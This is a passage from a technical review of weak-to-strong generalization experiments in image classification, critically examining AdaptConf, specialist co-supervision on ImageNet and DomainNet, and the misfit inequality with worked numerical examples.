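| MobileNet-V1 (71.57) to ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.22 | 76.52 | 76.64 | 76.94 |
| ResNet-50 (80.36) to MAE ViT-B, ImageNet | 83.53 | 83.62 | 83.70 | 83.86 |
| ResNet-101 (67.42) to MAE ViT-B, iNaturalist | 75.28 | 75.60 | 75.90 | 76.03 |

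ResNet-50 appears both as a student, with a ceiling of 76.22 percent, and as a teacher, with 80.36 percent. The architecture is the same, so the gap of about four points must come from how each was trained.

On CIFAR-100, AdaptConf raised the accuracy of 11 students by 0.55 to 2.06 points over training on true labels alone. In one pair, the teacher was MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, with 66.85 percent accuracy, and the student was a ResNet-50, which reached 80.43 percent when trained on true labels. Adding the teacher through plain distillation lowered the student's accuracy to 78.64 percent. The student reached 80.75 percent with the fixed confidence loss and 80.98 percent with AdaptConf. A teacher that lags by almost 14 points can evidently hurt a student even when the student also trains on the correct labels, and giving the student's own predictions some weight prevented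 that here.

These runs are the basis for the boldest claim in the paper's abstract, that the method "surpasses the outcomes of fine-tuning strong models with whole datasets". The students did beat fine-tuning, by 83.86 percent to 83.53 on ImageNet and 76.03 percent to 75.28 on iNaturalist. But they were trained on the whole dataset, including the true labels, and also had a teacher. The result resembles the reversed distillation of Yuan and colleagues, in which a weaker teacher adds a little to what the correct labels already provide. Plain distillation also beats fine-tuning on the correct labels in all four rows, so the gain is not specific to AdaptConf. Without the true labels, AdaptConf's student gets 82.51 percent on ImageNet, about one point below fine-tuning on the correct labels, and 71.99 percent on iNaturalist, more than three points below.

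Two further sets of experiments are less informative than they look. One is few-shot learning, where a network has to sort pictures into five new classes after seeing one or five examples of each. Guo and colleagues report a gain of 3.38 points for the best single-example result, but their own accuracies, 62.29 percent with AdaptConf and 60.91 percent without a teacher, differ by 1.38 points. The other three gains in that table are also about two points too high. In a later stage of the few-shot training, two of the four teachers score higher than the student does without a teacher, so they aren't weak supervisors.

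The other set uses CIFAR labels that Guo and colleagues deliberately corrupted. They replaced some labels at random and swapped others for similar classes, such as cat for dog. On CIFAR-10, AdaptConf's student matches the student without a teacher to two decimal places. On CIFAR-100, it scores 0.81 points higher with swapped labels and 0.44 points higher with random ones.

### Runs on the teacher's labels alone

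In seven pairs, the student learned only from the teacher's soft labels. Guo and colleagues report only accuracies, so the PGRs here are calculated from their figures. For the MAE student on ImageNet, for example, the PGR with AdaptConf is (82.51 − 80.36) / (83.53 − 80.36) = 2.15/3.17, or 68 percent. The table lists each student's accuracy, with its PGR in brackets, both in percent. The ceilings are the accuracies of the same students trained on true labels alone.

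| Teacher and student | Teacher | Ceiling | Plain distillation | Fixed confidence loss | AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to MAE ViT-B, ImageNet | 80.36 | 83.53 | 82.32 (62) | 82.38 (64) | 82.51 (68) |
| ResNet-101 to MAE ViT-B, iNaturalist | 67.42 | 75.28 | 71.57 (53) | 71.73 (55) | 71.99 (58) |
| MobileNet-V2 to ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 66.85 | 80.43 | 73.32 (48) | 74.48 (56) | 74.67 (58) |
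| MobileNet-V2 to VGG13, CIFAR-100 | 66.85 | 75.26 | 72.13 (63) | 72.51 (67) | 72.93 (72) |
| ShuffleNet-V1 to ResNet32×4, CIFAR-100 | 72.40 | 79.90 | 77.92 (74) | 78.25 (78) | 78.48 (81) |
| ShuffleNet-V1 to WRN-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 72.40 | 77.20 | 76.45 (84) | 76.37 (83) | 76.66 (89) |
| ShuffleNet-V2 to ResNet32×4, CIFAR-100 | 74.44 | 79.90 | 78.27 (70) | 78.81 (80) | 79.04 (84) |

Every student beats its teacher under all three objectives, but none reaches its ceiling. Plain distillation recovers between 48 and 84 percent of the gap, and AdaptConf adds a useful but smaller 4 to 14 percentage points of PGR.

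The 68 percent on ImageNet isn't comparable to the 42 or 57 percent that AlexNet's ViT-B/8 student recovered, because the experiments differ too much. The ResNet-50 was only 3.17 points below its student's ceiling, while AlexNet was about 18 points below. The MAE student was also fine-tuned in full, whereas the DINO student was a linear probe trained on 40,000 images.

Which images the teacher labelled probably matters even more. AlexNet labelled only pictures it had not trained on. Guo and colleagues mention no such split, and in ordinary distillation the teacher and the student share one training set. If they did the same, the teacher's labels passed some ground truth to the student, as in the born-again experiments. The ResNet-50 would then be wrong on fewer than 20 percent of the training images, and the PGR would overstate how well the student copes with errors.

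The CIFAR-100 students started from random weights, so they had no pretrained features for the weak labels to draw out. The ResNet-50 still gained almost 8 points on MobileNet-V2. This may be partly because its architecture picks up regular patterns more easily than the teacher's particular mistakes, and partly because the soft labels contain some information about the ground truth. The five CIFAR-100 pairs are evidence about distillation into a better architecture. Only the two MAE students test whether weak labels can draw out what a model learned in self-supervised pretraining.

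Guo and colleagues also tried older methods that train the student to imitate more than the teacher's answers, and these did worse. FitNet, which trains the student to match the teacher's intermediate features, reached 81.02 percent accuracy on the teacher-only ImageNet run, a PGR of 21 percent. Relational distillation, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's measure of similarity between images, reached 80.98 percent, a PGR of 20 percent. On iNaturalist, FitNet's PGR was 34 percent, against 53 percent for plain distillation. Guo and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher's intermediate features mislead a strong student more than its soft predictions do, which fits the idea behind the confidence loss that a better student should copy less.

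### Is the extra gain real?

On ImageNet, AdaptConf beats plain distillation by 0.19 percentage points, or 95 images out of 50,000. Both students classify the same test images, so the uncertainty in this difference depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 5 percent of the images, which is a guess, the standard error of the difference is √(0.05/50,000), or 0.1 points, and the margin is just under two standard errors. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty. Guo and colleagues averaged the CIFAR-100 results over three runs but published no spread, and they don't mention repeated runs for ImageNet or iNaturalist, so the ImageNet margin is weak evidence on its own.

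AdaptConf's consistency is more persuasive, since it comes first in all seven teacher-only pairs. If it were only as good as plain distillation, it would have a 1 in 128 chance of beating plain distillation in all seven. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because several pairs share a teacher, a student or a test set. Developers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. AdaptConf has a temperature to tune, and Guo and colleagues mention no separate set of images for choosing it.

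The fixed confidence loss accounts for much of the improvement. Over the five CIFAR-100 pairs, it beats plain distillation by 0.47 points on average, and AdaptConf adds another 0.27. Both losses also make the training targets sharper, which might help by itself, so it is unclear how much of either gain comes from resisting the teacher's errors. Plain distillation from a sharpened version of the teacher's labels would have been a useful control. It would also have helped to measure the share of the teacher's mistakes that each student repeats. Burns and colleagues did this on text and found that the confidence loss lowered that share.

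The better argument for AdaptConf is that it needs less tuning. Guo and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 in the fixed loss and the temperature from 0.1 to 8 in AdaptConf. Accuracy varied more with α than with temperature, and AdaptConf's average was higher. The ranges aren't really equivalent, because the teacher's weight drops to a tenth at α = 0.9 but can't fall below half under AdaptConf's printed formula. Still, a method that can't be set very badly is valuable when there are no true labels to reveal a bad setting.

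Independent tests support that advantage more clearly than they support the gain over plain distillation. In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with several baselines, including AdaptConf. Their student was CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, and their data came from DomainNet, which contains images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, sketches and infographics. For each style, they trained a small network on true labels and used it to label held-out images, as in the OpenAI design. They then trained a linear probe on CLIP's features using those labels.

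Averaged over the six styles, students reached 61.07 percent with plain distillation, 60.69 with AdaptConf and 54.01 with the fixed confidence loss. The teachers averaged 58.47 percent, so the fixed loss left students worse than their teachers. With that loss, the student scored far below its teacher on two styles, with 18.37 percent against 31.71 on infographics and 30.59 against 46.70 on quick line drawings. AdaptConf avoided drops this large. It scored 33.78 percent on infographics, though plain distillation did better there, with 35.78.

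AdaptConf did better elsewhere in the same paper. Across five teachers for the clip-art images, its probes averaged 68.61 percent, against 68.00 for plain distillation. On OfficeHome, a smaller collection of everyday objects in four styles, it was ahead by about 2.4 points. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdaptConf gained about one point over plain training when a DINO student was trained on AlexNet's labels, and that the fixed loss did slightly better.

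The best DomainNet result came from changing the classifier. Li and colleagues replaced the linear probe with one adjustable vector per class, initialized each vector with CLIP's encoding of the class name, and trained them with an ordinary distillation loss. The method reached 64.74 percent, 3.67 points above the best linear probe. The class names give the student information that neither the teacher's labels nor a DINO network contains, so the method doesn't carry over directly to the experiments with AlexNet. But the gain is about ten times the difference between AdaptConf and plain distillation on the same images.

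## Several specialist teachers, on ImageNet and DomainNet, February 2024

AdaptConf changes how closely a student follows its teacher but leaves the teacher's labels unchanged. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, tried to improve the labels by replacing the single weak supervisor with several specialists, each covering part of the task. Their students recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than students with one teacher. Much of this gain may come from more accurate labels, and the experiments don't show how much comes from specialisation.

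### PGR falls as the gap widens

Liu and Alahi first tested how much the quality of a single teacher matters. They gave AlexNet a new classification head and trained it for different numbers of steps, which produced supervisors ranging from poor to fairly good. Each one taught the same DINO vision transformer, whose strong ceiling was 74 percent. PGR was high when the supervisor's accuracy was close to the ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened.

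OpenAI's two DINO students had shown a similar pattern, in that the one with the wider gap recovered a smaller share of it. But those students also differed in architecture and training length. Liu and Alahi changed only the teacher's head, so their comparison is cleaner.

As with OpenAI's students, a lower PGR doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain in points. Stopping training early is only one way to make a teacher worse. A half-trained head may consistently confuse the same pairs of classes, and a student can't average out such errors. A different network with the same accuracy might make more scattered mistakes and teach better.

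*Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) reports that image classifiers reached a target accuracy up to 4.8 times faster when a weaker teacher guided only the early part of training. Teachers that were too weak gave less useful guidance.

### One generalist, then levels of specialists

Liu and Alahi argue that human supervisors are hard to improve, but that experts in many fields already exist. An expert may know far less overall than a superhuman model and still supervise it usefully within one field. Liu and Alahi therefore arrange the weak supervisors in a hierarchy. At the top, one generalist covers the whole task. The next level divides the task between two specialists, and later levels divide it among more specialists with narrower fields.

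The design comes from the hierarchical mixture of experts, a method from the early 1990s. For one level of specialists, the probability of class y for image x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where z stands for a specialist's field and the sum runs over all the fields. The difficult part is p(z | x), the choice of field. Ordinary mixtures of experts learn it from correct labels, which a weak-to-strong experiment doesn't have. Majority voting doesn't help either, because only one of the specialists may know the right class.

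Liu and Alahi use the student itself to make the choice:

1. The student trains on the generalist's labels, as it would with a single teacher.
2. For each training image, the program takes the student's current prediction ŷ as a stand-in for the missing true label. It picks the specialist with the highest p(z | x) · p(ŷ | x, z). The first factor can come from a separate domain classifier or be equal for all specialists. The second is the probability that the specialist gives to the student's class.
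3. The chosen specialist labels the image. Its label may differ from the student's prediction.
4. The program filters the labels with the help of "local" students, one for each specialist. A label has to agree with the local student's prediction (teacher-student consistency), and that prediction has to agree with the main student's (local-global consistency). Agreement on the top three classes is enough.
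5. The main student trains on the remaining labels, and the program repeats steps 2 to 5 with the next level of specialists.

Liu and Alahi's filter is deliberately loose, removing only a few suspicious labels in each round. A common alternative is to discard a fixed share of the labels, starting with those that differ most from the student's predictions, but this requires knowing roughly how many labels are wrong. Liu and Alahi found that existing methods for estimating the share of wrong labels were far off in their setting, because these methods assume that models or examples are independent.

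The procedure loosely resembles expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. The expectation step estimates the hidden part from the current model, and the maximization step refits the model to the result. Here, the hidden part is the right specialist for each image, so choosing specialists corresponds to the expectation step and retraining the student to the maximization step. Standard expectation-maximization never makes the model fit the observed data worse from one round to the next, as long as the data stay the same. Liu and Alahi bring in new teachers at every level and discard labels, so a later round could make the student worse.

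### One photograph at the two-specialist level

The released code splits ImageNet's classes by their order in the standard list. The first of two specialists covers the first 500 classes, which include all the animals, and the second covers the other 500, which are mostly objects.

Suppose the generalist's student receives a photograph of a beagle and wrongly ranks foxhound first, with a probability of 0.4, ahead of beagle at 0.3 and basset at 0.1. The first specialist gives foxhound a probability of 0.3, while the second, whose head has never trained on dogs, gives it 0.001. If both fields are equally likely beforehand, the first specialist is the right one with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.001), or 99.7 percent.

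The program therefore uses the label from the first specialist, which has only 500 classes to tell apart and ranks beagle first. If the local student also predicts beagle, the label passes both checks, because beagle is among the main student's top three classes. The main student then trains on the correct label although its own prediction was wrong, because that prediction was in the correct half of the class list.

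The procedure can also confirm a mistake. Acoustic guitar is in the first half of the list and electric guitar in the second. If the student mistakes an acoustic guitar for an electric one, the program picks the second specialist, whose head was never trained on acoustic guitars. This specialist will probably choose electric guitar too. The local student learned from the same specialist and is likely to agree, so the wrong label passes both checks.

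Giving each specialist a narrower field creates more boundaries of this kind. With four specialists, one boundary falls between the malamute and the Siberian husky, two breeds that are hard to tell apart. Whenever the student confuses them, it selects a specialist that is very unlikely to give the right answer.

### Results on ImageNet

Liu and Alahi used levels of two, four and eight specialists, with each specialist covering 500, 250 and 125 classes respectively. Every weak supervisor consisted of AlexNet's pretrained convolutional layers and a linear head. The student was a linear probe on DINOv2 features. As in OpenAI's experiment, it was trained on 40,000 of the validation images and tested on the other 10,000. Liu and Alahi ran everything with three random seeds, using both hard and soft labels. They included hard labels because soft ones can help a student for reasons unrelated to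 weak-to-strong generalization, as the research on reversed distillation had shown.

When an oracle that knows the true class chose the specialist, the specialists' accuracy as a group rose by more than 5 percentage points with each doubling of their number. Eight specialists therefore outperformed the generalist by more than 15 points. Choosing the specialist by the student's prediction gave about two thirds of this gain, or roughly 10 points. Accuracy was still rising at eight specialists.

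Part of the oracle's advantage comes from ruling out the 875 classes outside the correct group, rather than from the specialists' expertise. Narrowing the choice to 125 classes would raise even a random guesser's accuracy from 0.1 to 0.8 percent. To control for this, researchers could keep the generalist but let it choose only among the classes in the correct group. They could run the same control with the group that contains the student's prediction. If the generalist's labels then improved almost as much as they do with specialists, the gain would come mainly from the student's own knowledge, and the specialists would add little.

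With eight specialists and filtering, the students beat the single-teacher baseline "by more than 15% in performance gap recovery" (PGR), with both hard and soft labels. This almost certainly means percentage points, because the released plotting script shows PGR on a percentage scale. Filtering improved the result in every case tested.

The plotting script also compares every student with the generalist's accuracy, even when the student learned from specialists. The next table shows why this matters, using invented accuracies based on an assumed ceiling of 74 percent and the roughly 10-point improvement in the labels.

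| Teachers | Accuracy of the labels | Student accuracy | PGR relative to the generalist | PGR relative to the student's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 40% | 53% | 38% | 38% |
| Eight specialists | 50% | 58% | 53% | 33% |

Relative to the generalist, PGR rises by 15 points, about as much as Liu and Alahi report. But the student with eight teachers is only 8 points more accurate than its labels, compared with 13 points for the student with one teacher. In this example, specialists produce a more accurate student but less weak-to-strong generalization. Only the student's accuracy matters to someone who wants the most accurate student, but the gain in PGR alone doesn't show that students are better at overcoming wrong labels.

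### How weak are the teachers, and which student learns from them?

Liu and Alahi kept their supervisors weak to create a large gap. They write that they trained the heads for one epoch, but the released script stops earlier, using heads saved after 1,000 steps of 256 images, about a fifth of an epoch. OpenAI's fully trained AlexNet, with 56.6 percent accuracy, would have been an obvious single teacher to compare with the eight specialists.

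The code also gives every head the same number of training steps, however few classes it covers. After 1,000 steps, the generalist's head has trained on about 256 images per class and each of the eight specialists on about 2,048. Since the heads are far from fully trained, the extra training per class could alone explain much of the specialists' advantage. Training the generalist for 8,000 steps would test this. Human specialists also get more practice in their own field, so the setup isn't unrealistic, but it doesn't separate the effect of dividing the task from that of more training.

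It is also unclear which student produced the published results. Liu and Alahi name a ViT-B/14, the base-sized DINOv2 network with 14-pixel patches, but the released ImageNet script loads ViT-S/14, which has about a quarter as many parameters. The plotting script sets the ceiling at 74 percent. Liu and Alahi give the same ceiling for the DINO transformer in their test of the gap, and OpenAI's notes list it for the original DINO ViT-B/8. All these networks are unlikely to have the same ceiling. If the ceiling were 80 percent, the 5-point accuracy gain in the table would correspond to 12.5 points of PGR, not 15.

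The code also favours all the students by recording each one's highest test accuracy from any epoch, a use of true labels that Burns and colleagues call "cheating". This applies to the single-teacher student too, so it inflates the PGRs more than the difference between them. However, the code is a simplified version of the method that leaves out the local students, so it may not match the published runs in every respect.

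### DomainNet's six styles

On ImageNet, the specialists divide the classes. Liu and Alahi also tested specialists that know all the classes but only some styles of image. For this they used DomainNet, the dataset that also served in the later CLIP test of AdaptConf. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, built it to study how classifiers cope with unfamiliar kinds of picture. Its roughly 600,000 images are spread unevenly over the six styles:

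| Style | Images per category, roughly |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 510 |
| Quick line drawings | 500 |
| Paintings | 220 |
| Sketches | 220 |
| Clip art | 150 |
| Infographics | 150 |

The line drawings come from players of the online game Quick, Draw!. For the other styles, Peng and colleagues entered a category and a style, such as "aeroplane painting", into image search engines and downloaded 1.2 million results. Twenty people spent about 2,500 hours checking the results. Two of them checked each image, keeping it only if both accepted it, which left 423,500 images.

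Liu and Alahi divided the styles at two levels. The first level had two specialists, one for clip art, quick drawings and sketches, and the other for infographics, paintings and photographs. The second level had six specialists, one for each style. They trained the student's linear head on 80,000 images and tested it on another 20,000. With six specialists and filtering, PGR was higher than with one teacher by 17 percentage points for hard labels and 14 points for soft labels. Going from two to six specialists helped most when filtering was used.

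Liu and Alahi test the student only on the six styles that the six specialists trained on. The experiment shows that specialists can help with a varied set of images, but it doesn't test whether a student can handle a style that none of its teachers trained on. Photographs and quick drawings make up nearly 60 percent of DomainNet. If the test set has similar proportions, the average mostly reflects those two styles.

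### When the student picks the teacher that agrees with it

Choosing a teacher by the student's prediction is riskier on DomainNet than on ImageNet. An ImageNet specialist is useful only for its own classes, so the student's prediction selects a group of classes and the specialist still chooses the class within that group. On DomainNet, all six specialists can output any of the 345 categories, and the formula favours the specialist that assigns the highest probability to the student's predicted class.

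Suppose the student mistakes a sketch of a violin for a guitar. The sketch specialist gives violin a probability of 0.8 and guitar 0.1, while the clip-art specialist gives guitar 0.5. If all fields have equal weight, the program uses the clip-art specialist's label, guitar, instead of the sketch specialist's. A domain classifier would prevent this if it identified the image as a sketch with enough confidence. Liu and Alahi allow for such a classifier, but they don't say whether they used one on DomainNet, and the released code covers only ImageNet.

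The student's predictions aren't an independent check on the labels either. In the ImageNet code, the student chooses specialists for the same 40,000 images it has just trained on with the generalist's labels, so it has probably learned some of the generalist's mistakes on those images. Researchers could reduce this problem by training two students on half of the images each and having each choose the specialists for the other half.

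Both versions of the method also depend on knowing what each specialist's field covers. The ImageNet code contains a table that assigns every class to a specialist, and the DomainNet experiment defines the fields by the dataset's style labels. Real fields overlap and leave gaps, so even though people often know roughly what a human expert is good at, someone would have to set the boundaries for a task that the supervisors only partly understand.

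Several teachers can do worse than the best one alone. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on labels from three smaller ones, each of which covered the whole task of judging answers to science questions. Summing the three teachers' training losses with preset weights gave a PGR of 66 percent, compared with 71 percent for the best teacher alone. A method that estimates a distribution of opinions behind the labels reached 76 percent. Liu and Alahi compare their specialists only with a single teacher, so we don't know whether eight generalists, combined well, would have helped the image student as much. A 2025 rerun compared the method with other approaches.

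A theoretical result suggests that no rule for choosing teachers can be reliable without some correct labels. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study linear students trained on a weighted mixture of several supervisors' outputs, with squared error as the measure. In one of their examples, each of two supervisors produces the same outputs under two possible truths. The best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 under one truth and 3/8 under the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, because everything observable is identical.

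Li and Cai also prove that correct labels can close this gap, and that the number of labels needed to choose the weights depends on the number of supervisors, not on the number of features in the student. Their result doesn't apply directly to Liu and Alahi's method, because their theory uses the same weights for every input, while Liu and Alahi choose a specialist for each image and know which classes it covers. Knowing the classes isn't enough to tell which group an image belongs to, so the method still relies on the student for that, and the student may be wrong.

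*Trust Functions* (2026), a later paper on language models, uses correctly labelled examples to train a separate network that predicts which of the weak teacher's labels are reliable. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest scores. The labelled examples needn't come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. In such a system, a student's wrong answer can't be used as evidence that the answer is correct. A small labelled set would also make Liu and Alahi's method easier to check. With 400 correctly labelled images, one could estimate, with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, how often the student picks the wrong specialist.

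## Explaining the gain: disagreement with the teacher and training time, 2025

Specialists can give a student better labels, but that doesn't explain why a student becomes more accurate than the labels it trains on. One clue is that in OpenAI's text experiments, students that disagreed more with their supervisors also improved more. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) formalized this observation in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit, which is the difference that remains between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. In 2025 researchers extended the result to classifiers and tested it with AlexNet and DINO.

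### The misfit inequality

The theorem applies to models that output a number and train with squared loss. Let d(f, g) be the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, averaged over all inputs. Then

d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher),

where the last term is the misfit.

Take the two beagles to which a DINO student could give only one score, and add two foxhounds that it can't tell apart either. Each model outputs a score for "beagle":

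| Picture | Truth | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| First beagle | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second beagle | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| First foxhound | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second foxhound | 0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Under squared loss, the student fits the teacher best by averaging the teacher's scores within each pair. The teacher's error is 0.165, and the misfit between student and teacher is 0.065. The student's error is 0.100, exactly the teacher's error minus the misfit.

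The proof is geometric. It represents each model as a point whose coordinates are its outputs on all the inputs. The functions that the student can express form a region, and training moves the student to the point in that region closest to the teacher, called the teacher's projection. In the example, the region is a plane containing every list of scores in which the two beagles score the same and the two foxhounds score the same. The truth lies in this plane too. The line from teacher to student meets the plane at a right angle, so Pythagoras's theorem gives an exact equality.

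In general, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, which gives the inequality. If the angle were smaller, a short step from the student towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher, so the student would not have been at the closest point.

The argument needs three assumptions:

- The student can represent the truth exactly, using its pretrained features and the part that it trains.
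- Its region is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the region is also in it. A linear layer on frozen features satisfies this for squared loss. Fine-tuning a whole network generally doesn't.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the weak labels over all inputs, not just over a sample.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the teacher works or how it learned the task. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version that relaxes the first and third assumptions. If the best function available to the student has an error of ε, the bound gains a term proportional to √ε, so an error of only 0.01 adds a constant times 0.1. Further terms account for the limited sample. They shrink only with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

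Researchers can measure misfit without true labels, but to use it as a sign of how much a student has improved, they also need to know that the student's features suit the task. For example, a much poorer student that has to give all four pictures the same score gives them 0.4, the average of the teacher's scores. Its misfit is 0.105, higher than before, but its error is 0.26, worse than the teacher's 0.165.

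Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing, from several teachers, the one with the smallest difference between its own error and the misfit. This also requires some correct labels, because the teacher's error can't be measured without them.

### From squared error to class probabilities

ImageNet classifiers output probabilities and usually train with cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to this case. They used the fact that Pythagoras's theorem also has a version for Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference that includes squared distance. Another member is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two lists of class probabilities:

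KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Averaged over images, and under the same three assumptions, the new inequality is

CE(truth, student) ≤ CE(truth, teacher) − KL(student ‖ teacher),

where CE is cross-entropy. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order matters. The student has to minimise KL(student ‖ teacher), with its own probabilities first. Ordinary distillation, which OpenAI used for the DINO students, puts the teacher's probabilities first.

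The two objectives give different students even in the simplest case. For the two beagles, ordinary distillation averages the teacher's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3. The reversed objective averages their log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which gives 0.66. The teacher's cross-entropy loss on the two pictures is 0.655, and the students compare as follows:

| Objective | Student's probability | Student's loss | Gain over teacher | KL(student ‖ teacher) |
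|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, teacher first | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.144 | 0.252 |
| Reversed, student first | 0.66 | 0.412 | 0.243 | 0.243 |

The gain equals the misfit under the reversed objective but is much smaller than the misfit under the ordinary one, so the inequality fails in that case.

Another problem is that linear probes with a softmax output do not form a convex set, because the average of two such classifiers is generally not a classifier of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train k probes, or "heads", on the same frozen features and average their probabilities, using trainable weights that sum to 1. The set of such averages gets closer to convex as k grows, and the remaining error in the bound is of order √(c/k) for c classes.

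With 100 heads, that error is too large for the theorem to guarantee any improvement on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The proof multiplies √(c/k) by a constant that grows as the student's smallest probabilities shrink, and with 1,000 classes at least one probability must be 0.001 or less. The resulting error term is at least c²/(2√k), which is 5 for CIFAR-10's 10 classes and 50,000 for ImageNet's 1,000. Guessing uniformly among the classes gives a loss of only 2.3 and 6.9 respectively. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their measurements fit the inequality much more tightly than the theorem would suggest, so the evidence for misfit on images comes from those measurements.

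### AlexNet and DINO again

For the image tests, Mulgund and Pabbaraju kept AlexNet as the teacher and used the two students from OpenAI's experiment, DINO's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8. They trained AlexNet once on true labels, then used AlexNet's labels and the reversed objective to train 100 combined heads on each student's frozen features. They did this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and averaged the results over 10 runs.

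On both datasets, the student with the larger misfit had the lower test loss and the higher accuracy. This agrees with the theory, but the comparison includes only two students per dataset. The students also differ in the quality of their features. A better network would probably have both a lower loss and more disagreements with AlexNet, even if misfit were a poor guide to the gain among equally good students. Varying the teacher while keeping the student fixed would be a stronger test.

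In the image tests and in similar tests on text, the misfit was consistently larger than the reduction in loss, although the theory predicts that it should be no larger, apart from the error term. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this discrepancy to the first assumption. Even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss, so they couldn't represent the truth exactly.

They then replaced the true labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best strong model trained on true labels. This guarantees that the first assumption holds, and the misfit then matched the gain much more closely. The result supports their explanation of the discrepancy, but the check measures how far the student moves towards that strong model, including its mistakes, rather than towards the true labels.

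In another test, they tried 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads on ViT-B/8. On CIFAR-10, more heads reduced the difference between misfit and gain, with little further improvement at the upper end. ImageNet didn't show this trend, and they suspect that 100 heads are too few for 1,000 classes. Matching the √(c/k) of CIFAR-10 with 100 heads would take 10,000 heads on ImageNet. ViT-B/8 outputs 768 features, so even 100 ImageNet heads have about 77 million weights, nearly as many as the network itself.

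Mulgund and Pabbaraju also remark that their ViT-B/8 student was more accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's, which had reached 64.2 percent. They say the two students differed only in how the probe was trained, but they made two changes to that training. They reversed the divergence and replaced one head with 100. OpenAI's released code also reached 66.6 percent with ordinary distillation and a single head, so exceeding 64.2 percent isn't much evidence for the new method. Mulgund and Pabbaraju leave a direct comparison of the two methods to future work.

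### Lower loss, lower accuracy

The inequality concerns loss, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju state that it guarantees nothing about accuracy. A student can have lower loss than its teacher and still be less accurate. For example, a teacher might assign beagle probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 to three beagles that the student can't tell apart, with foxhound as the only alternative. The teacher classifies two of them correctly. Under the reversed objective, the student gives all three a beagle probability of 0.22. Its loss is 1.51, compared with the teacher's 1.88, but it misclassifies all three as foxhounds.

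Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the student gains more on the third picture than it loses on the other two, whereas top-1 accuracy counts each picture equally. The reversed objective isn't always better. In this example, ordinary distillation would give the beagles a probability of 0.40 and a loss of 0.91, though it would still misclassify all three.

An improvement in loss therefore can't be converted into a PGR based on accuracy. Loss and accuracy improved together for the DINO students on ImageNet, but someone without true labels couldn't check this.

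### Errors the student can copy

The geometry also explains why consistent errors do more harm than random ones. If the teacher gives both beagles a score of 0.3, the student can reproduce that exactly, so the misfit and the gain are both zero.

Burns and colleagues compared errors the student could easily copy with random errors on text, using linear probes on a language model's features. The supervisor's probe used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy the supervisor perfectly by ignoring the rest. Students trained on its labels improved little. Random errors at the same rate did much less damage, because the student largely averaged them out.

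A standard result for linear regression is that a least-squares model with d features, trained on N examples, fits about d/N of the variance of independent noise in the labels. For the 40,000 images in OpenAI's ImageNet experiment, that is 1.9 percent for the ViT-B/8's 768 features and 5.1 percent for the ResNet-50's 2,048. These figures are only a rough guide because the ImageNet probes minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error.

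AlexNet mislabels 43.4 percent of the images. If it spread those errors evenly over the 999 wrong classes, each wrong class would receive about 0.04 percent of the labels for a typical class, and the correct label would still be by far the most common. Students trained on such labels should come close to their ceilings. The DINO students recovered only about 40 to 70 percent of the gap, so their features can probably express a good part of AlexNet's errors. This is plausible because both networks have to distinguish similar breeds from the same kinds of visual evidence.

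### When the teacher and the student use different features

The student can also improve on a teacher that is quite capable of the task. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) studied teachers whose errors come mainly from noise in their training labels. In their example of recognising a car's brand, one model may rely on the car's shape and another on its logo. If noisy labels cause the first model to learn the wrong brands for some shapes, its mistakes will look random with respect to the logos that the second model uses.

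In their analysis, both models are linear regressions on fixed features. The teacher learns from n true labels with noise variance σ², and the student learns from N weak labels. The relevant features span d_w independent directions for the teacher and d_s for the student. A further quantity, d_o, measures the overlap between the two. The teacher's error from label noise is σ²d_w/n. The student's is

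σ² / (n − d_w − 1) × [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)].

The student inherits all the noise in the directions it shares with the teacher, no matter how many weak labels it gets. It reduces the noise in the directions that only the teacher uses by a factor of d_s/N.

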